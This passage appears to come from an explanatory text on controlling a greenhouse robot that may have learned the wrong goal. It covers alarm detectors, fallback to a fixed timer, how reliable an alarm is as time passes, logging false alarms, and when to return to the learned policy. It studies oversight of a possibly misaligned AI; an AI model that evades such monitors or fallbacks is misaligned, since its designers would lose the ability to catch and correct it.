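w · L_wrong > L_fallback

Suppose that until the alarm clears, a robot with the wrong goal loses 0.8 of the return, the fixed timer loses 0.2 and stopping loses 0.9. Stopping is then never worthwhile, because it loses more than letting a robot with the wrong goal continue. Switching to the timer is worthwhile when w, the probability that the robot has the wrong goal, is above 0.25.

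The right response to an alarm can depend on the time of year. Suppose a detector catches 60% of distinguishing situations, which is optimistic given the CoinRun results, and raises a false alarm in 2% of other cases. At launch, when 1% of cases are distinguishing, an alarm means only a 23% chance that the robot is about to do the wrong thing, so it should carry on. By month twelve, when the share is 61%, the chance is 98%. The designers can program this change in advance by requiring less evidence to trigger the fallback as the forecast dates approach.

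They will also want a detailed log so they can learn from the alarms afterwards. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss vehicles in which a separate checker can reject the driving system's plan and switch to a minimal-risk fallback. They show that logging the checker's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously. It is also hard to tell whether an alarm was false, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. They recommend using data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. For the greenhouse, this means saving the images and soil readings from before each switch to the timer and replaying them in the simulator.

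The fallback also needs a rule for when the robot returns to its policy. If it returns as soon as the score drops, it may switch back and forth all day, turning the heater on and off. But a single false alarm in April would leave it on the timer for the rest of the season if it never returned. A sensible compromise is to return after a fixed period of normal readings, but to stay on the timer permanently after, say, the third alarm in a week.

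Ending the run on schedule doesn't require a detector. A clock can switch the robot to the timer on 14 August whether or not anyone has arrived, and even if every image that morning looks exactly like the ones from training.
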